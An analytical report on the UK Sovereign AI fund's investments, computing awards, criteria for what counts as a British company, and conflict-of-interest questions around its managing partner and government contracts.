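The fund has backed Isomorphic Labs, even though it is an Alphabet company. The UK government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* describes it as the fund's third equity investment, and Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* lists it among the companies advertising jobs. The technology news site The Stack noted that it is an odd fit for a startup fund.

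DSIT budgeted £49.8 million for buying shares in 2026–27. If all nine investments came from that budget, they averaged at most about £5.5 million, close to the average that Wise's plan for 40 to 50 companies allows.

Sovereign AI said in its May strategy that British companies had too often needed to raise money abroad, and that it existed to change this. So far it has mostly joined funding rounds that foreign investors led or dominated. American firms led the rounds for Isomorphic Labs and CuspAI, and all three private investors that the government named in Fractile's round are American.

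The fund also paid a higher price by investing late. CuspAI was valued at $520 million in September 2025 and $2.6 billion when the fund invested ten months later, according to Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* (2026). The same investment would have bought about five times as much of the company at the earlier valuation.

Potential Sciences is closer to what the fund said it would do. The company says it has rewritten quantum chemistry software to run on GPUs, so that it can calculate how molecules behave instead of waiting for laboratory results. Its AI can then learn from those calculations. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) says this approach could make the calculations 100 times cheaper. The company is raising a seed round, in which a few million pounds matters, and it needs the supercomputer time the fund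 is also providing.

### What did public money add to Ineffable Intelligence?

Ineffable's founder, David Silver, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. He worked there on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns from what succeeds. Silver wants to use it to build AI that makes its own discoveries and relies much less on human writing.

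Even a £10 million cheque would have been about 1.2% of Ineffable's first round. If the round bought a fifth of the company, that cheque would have bought roughly a quarter of 1%. A stake that small would not give the state a say in what Ineffable does, and investors who could find $1.1 billion could presumably have covered the fund's share too.

At the launch, Wise had defended small cheques on other grounds. He said the fund could introduce founders to the world's best investors and give them a "hotline" to the British Business Bank, according to Tech.eu. Silver already had Sequoia and Nvidia as investors, so he had little need for introductions. The British Business Bank also invested in Ineffable, but the government did not say whether the fund had brought the bank in.

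Quick visas may have been more useful. A company with $1.1 billion can easily pay for ten visas, but it competes with American laboratories for researchers, and a visa decision within a working day could help it hire them. The fund could have offered that without buying shares.

Joséphine Kant, the fund's investment partner, repeated Kendall's promise that founders would never have to choose between their ambition and their home. But Silver already worked in London, as a professor at University College London, and the government gave no evidence that he had been thinking of leaving. The public investment probably made little difference to whether Ineffable exists or where it is, but it does give taxpayers a chance to profit. If the company became ten times more valuable, a £10 million stake would be worth £100 million, before any dilution from later funding rounds. That is nearly half of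 what the fund originally had to spend on shares.

The government did not discuss safety when it announced the Ineffable deal. This is surprising because AI safety is one of the fund's five priorities, and Sovereign AI (2026) says Ineffable aims to build learning systems that go beyond the limits of human knowledge. None of the nine companies works mainly on making general-purpose AI safe.

### How far do Fractile and OLIX reduce dependence?

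The Cabinet Office said that backing Fractile would reduce Britain's dependence on "fragile overseas supply chains". This is only partly right. Fractile and OLIX both design chips in London and Bristol. Their chips could one day give British data centres an alternative to Nvidia, but the supply would still depend on factories abroad.

Fractile may also reduce dependence on specialised memory chips, a market that South Korean companies dominate, because it aims to do more of the calculation where the data is stored. OLIX is designing several chips, each for a different part of running a model. Both approaches could save money and electricity, but neither company has yet shown that customers will buy its chips in large numbers.

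Callosum may do as much for Britain's independence at far lower cost. Customers stay with Nvidia partly because so much software runs best on its chips. Callosum's software divides work between different kinds of chip, which should make it easier to add chips from other makers, including British ones. That would also help Fractile and OLIX find buyers, so the three investments make more sense together than separately.

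The fund's share of Fractile is probably tiny. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* repeated a Telegraph report that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds". That figure is almost certainly for the whole funding round rather than the fund's own investment, since the fund may have had only £218 million to buy shares in all companies before the autumn Budget.

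### Is Agon the clearest security case?

Agon builds a virtual battlefield in which armed forces can train and test AI, such as systems that defend against drones or keep working when an enemy jams communications. Training and testing with real equipment is slow and expensive. Tristam Constant, a former British Army officer, founded the company with Junaid Hussain, who also co-founded the defence company Cambridge Aerospace.

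The case for a domestic supplier is stronger here than for most AI. Realistic tests would reveal how British forces plan to fight and where their systems fail, so there is good reason not to rely on a company that answers to another government. Agon also doesn't have to beat the largest American laboratories to be useful. Buyers of defence companies must notify the government, so ministers could block a foreign takeover regardless of how many shares the state owned.

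The fund could also have made a noticeable difference to this round. The $70 million raised was worth about £54 million at late-November exchange rates, so a £10 million investment would have supplied nearly a fifth of it and bought about 3% of the company, which investors valued at $450 million.

The National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) already exists to back companies like Agon. Wraight (2026) reports in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* that the Agon investment was the two funds' first together and that the state's contribution is undisclosed. Without those figures, nobody outside government can tell whether Sovereign AI filled a gap or took a share that NSSIF would have bought.

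Agon also describes its mission as European. It has a second office in Berlin, and Constant told the Cabinet Office that it was building "in Europe, for Europe". That fits the idea of cooperation between middle powers better than the idea of a British national champion. A European focus also makes business sense because the British armed forces are a small market. The government did not announce any Ministry of Defence order with the investment. Agon's simulations will help soldiers only if they resemble the war those soldiers end up fighting.

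Augur is the other security investment. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in security start-up Augur* describes software that detects unusual behaviour in public places and follows incidents from one sensor to another. Access to Isambard-AI will let Augur train on larger multi-camera datasets, according to the same report. A British supplier could keep sensitive footage under British control. But the software could also make it easier to watch people who have done nothing wrong, and that risk is the same whoever owns the company.

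### Which companies received only computer time?

Six more companies received time on public supercomputers at the launch, but the fund had not announced an equity investment in any of them by early December. Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) puts the total at over 3 million GPU hours, worth about £14 million. That is up to £4.70 an hour, compared with the £1.50 to £3 that cloud companies commonly charged in 2025. The average award was a little over half the advertised maximum of 1 million hours.

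Prima Mente is training models on biological data to study diseases such as Alzheimer's, and Twig Bio designs microbes to make ingredients. Former DeepMind researchers founded Cursive, which is working on agents that improve with use. Odyssey builds "world models", which learn to simulate how an environment looks and behaves. Doubleword helps organisations run AI models cheaply on computers they control. It later won one of the fund's first public contracts.

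Cosine makes coding models that can run without an outside connection, for defence and other closely regulated industries. In June it brought together banks, defence contractors and infrastructure companies to help design Lumen Sovereign, a model it plans to train entirely on Isambard-AI, according to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*. City AM calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier model. Even the fund's maximum award would cover only a fraction of the computing a frontier model needs, so Cosine would have to find much more elsewhere or settle for a less ambitious model.

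Cosine's co-founder Yang Li said the award meant that Britain "stops renting its AI future from abroad" in the most sensitive sectors. Britain owns Isambard-AI, and no foreign company can switch it off overnight. But it runs on 5,400 Nvidia superchips, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, so Britain will depend on Nvidia again when it needs to replace them.

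### What makes a company British?

In May the government said that every company the fund supported had a "meaningful presence" in the UK. By August it was calling them "firmly anchored", which it defined as having their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of their talent in Britain. A company needs to meet only one of these four criteria, and none of them requires British ownership. The fund has different requirements for its other support. According to Sovereign AI, companies applying for computer time must do substantial AI research in the UK, and those seeking contracts must also be registered there.

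| Possible test | What Britain gets | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | British company law, public filings and usually tax | A foreign group can easily register a British subsidiary |
| Headquarters | Senior jobs and many of the decisions | CuspAI is based in Cambridge but is expanding on three continents |
| Ownership | Profits and votes | Isomorphic Labs has its headquarters in London and a powerful American shareholder |
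| Where people work | Jobs, taxes and know-how | Odyssey has research staff in Britain and operations in California |

Odyssey has two British founders, Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke, and *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* says it has a "significant UK team", so it can pass the research test. But the company can copy a model trained in Bristol to California in minutes, then build a product and hire most of its staff there. The free computing is good value for Britain if it helps the UK team grow, but not if it mainly saves an American business the cost of renting chips. The fund could check by asking Odyssey each year how many researchers it employs in each country.

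Isomorphic Labs is based in Britain and works there, but its ownership is much less British. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that Alphabet and its investment arm GV, both existing shareholders, took part in the new round. New investors included Temasek, owned by the Singaporean state, and MGX of Abu Dhabi. The fund's investment fits the argument about growth because the company creates skilled jobs in London. But it fits badly with DSIT's aim of relying less on a few foreign technology giants, because Alphabet will collect much of any profit.

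Britain and the Netherlands can both claim CuspAI. Sovereign AI (2026) presents it as a Cambridge success that can grow "because of" being in the UK. Its co-founder Max Welling is a professor in Amsterdam, and the Dutch state investor Invest-NL joined the same funding round, according to UKTN's *CuspAI raises £334m and launches AI Materials Foundry* (2026). GMX reported that the money will pay for expansion into Singapore and for larger teams in Cambridge, Amsterdam, Berlin, Tokyo and the United States. Britain and the Netherlands could both gain from this, but neither will get all the new jobs.

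In July Darling used freedom of information replies to show that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned. The fund had backed about ten companies by then, so that is probably three or four. Darling did not name them or explain what he counted as US-owned. A startup with an American parent company might qualify even if its founders and staff were all in London. In that case, the fund's offer to pay for a move to a British parent would fix the problem cheaply.

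The right test depends on why the state is investing. If the aim is growth, where people work matters most, because the local benefits are the best economic reason to have AI companies. If the aim is security, it matters more who controls the technology and whether it would keep running in a dispute. The fund could say which aim applies to each company and set conditions to match. Other national investment funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country, according to Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing*.

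### How does the fund handle conflicts of interest?

In October 2026 The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group, reported that the former firm of Suzanne Ashman, the fund's managing partner, had invested in two companies before the fund backed them. The fund has confirmed that she worked at LocalGlobe and Latitude, but not that her former firm invested in the two companies.

Overlaps like this are hard to avoid, because Britain has fairly few experienced technology investors and the government wanted to hire one. The overlaps still matter, because partners in venture firms commonly keep a right to part of the profits from older investments after they leave. If a public fund buys into one of those companies, it can help raise the value of that right. The fund has not said whether Ashman has any such interest.

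Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) says she takes no part in decisions that could involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests. She agreed the details with the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. The fund dates the declaration May 2026, but The Citizens said it appeared only in October. Dates on the fund's website are unreliable, since its article about the April investment in Ineffable is dated August.

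Ashman is also Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, as EMEA Finance noted. Ministers took no part in her appointment, and the fund says outside experts helped interview the candidates.

Standing aside is the normal remedy and may have worked here. But the declaration does not list the companies it applies to or name who took Ashman's place, so outsiders cannot check. It also covers only Ashman, although Wise, the chair, is still a partner at Balderton. The department whose permanent secretary approved the arrangements no longer exists. The fund could publish who stood aside from each investment decision, and why, without revealing anything commercially sensitive.

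The state also has a conflict of interest. It awarded the December chip contracts to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai less than four weeks after announcing that it had bought shares in Fractile. A large order makes a young company more valuable, so government buyers can improve the fund's results by choosing suppliers it has invested in. Lumai won a contract without being in the portfolio, which suggests that the competition was open to others. The government also planned from the start to be both an investor and a customer. But a losing company could reasonably ask how the buyers were kept separate from the fund.

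### How does the portfolio divide, and what are the results?

Seven of the nine equity investments mainly serve growth, and two, Augur and Agon, mainly serve security. Callosum, OLIX and Fractile could also make Britain somewhat less dependent on one chip supplier, and counting them would raise the number of equity investments that serve security to five. Among the six companies that received only computer time, Cosine mainly serves security, Doubleword comes closest to public services, and the other four mainly serve growth. By main purpose, that makes eleven companies for growth, three for security and one for public services.

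Isomorphic Labs, Potential Sciences and Prima Mente could all help NHS patients eventually. But patients would benefit just as much from a medicine designed by a foreign company, so these three are weak evidence that public services need British suppliers. The government is seeking such suppliers mainly through its separate contracts competition.

The fund announces how many companies it has backed and what they hope to do, but it has not published how many jobs they have created in Britain, their sales or any change in the value of its shares in them. Eight months is too short to judge a venture fund by its profits, but the fund could already publish a starting point for each company, such as how many people it employs in Britain, so that "anchoring" can be measured later.

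Some of the missing figures should become public anyway. Companies registered in Britain have to report the price of any new shares they issue to the public register and name their shareholders, so anyone will be able to work out roughly what the fund paid for its stake in such a company. British Technology Investments, through which the fund invests, also has to file accounts, which should eventually show whether the shares it holds have gained or lost value.
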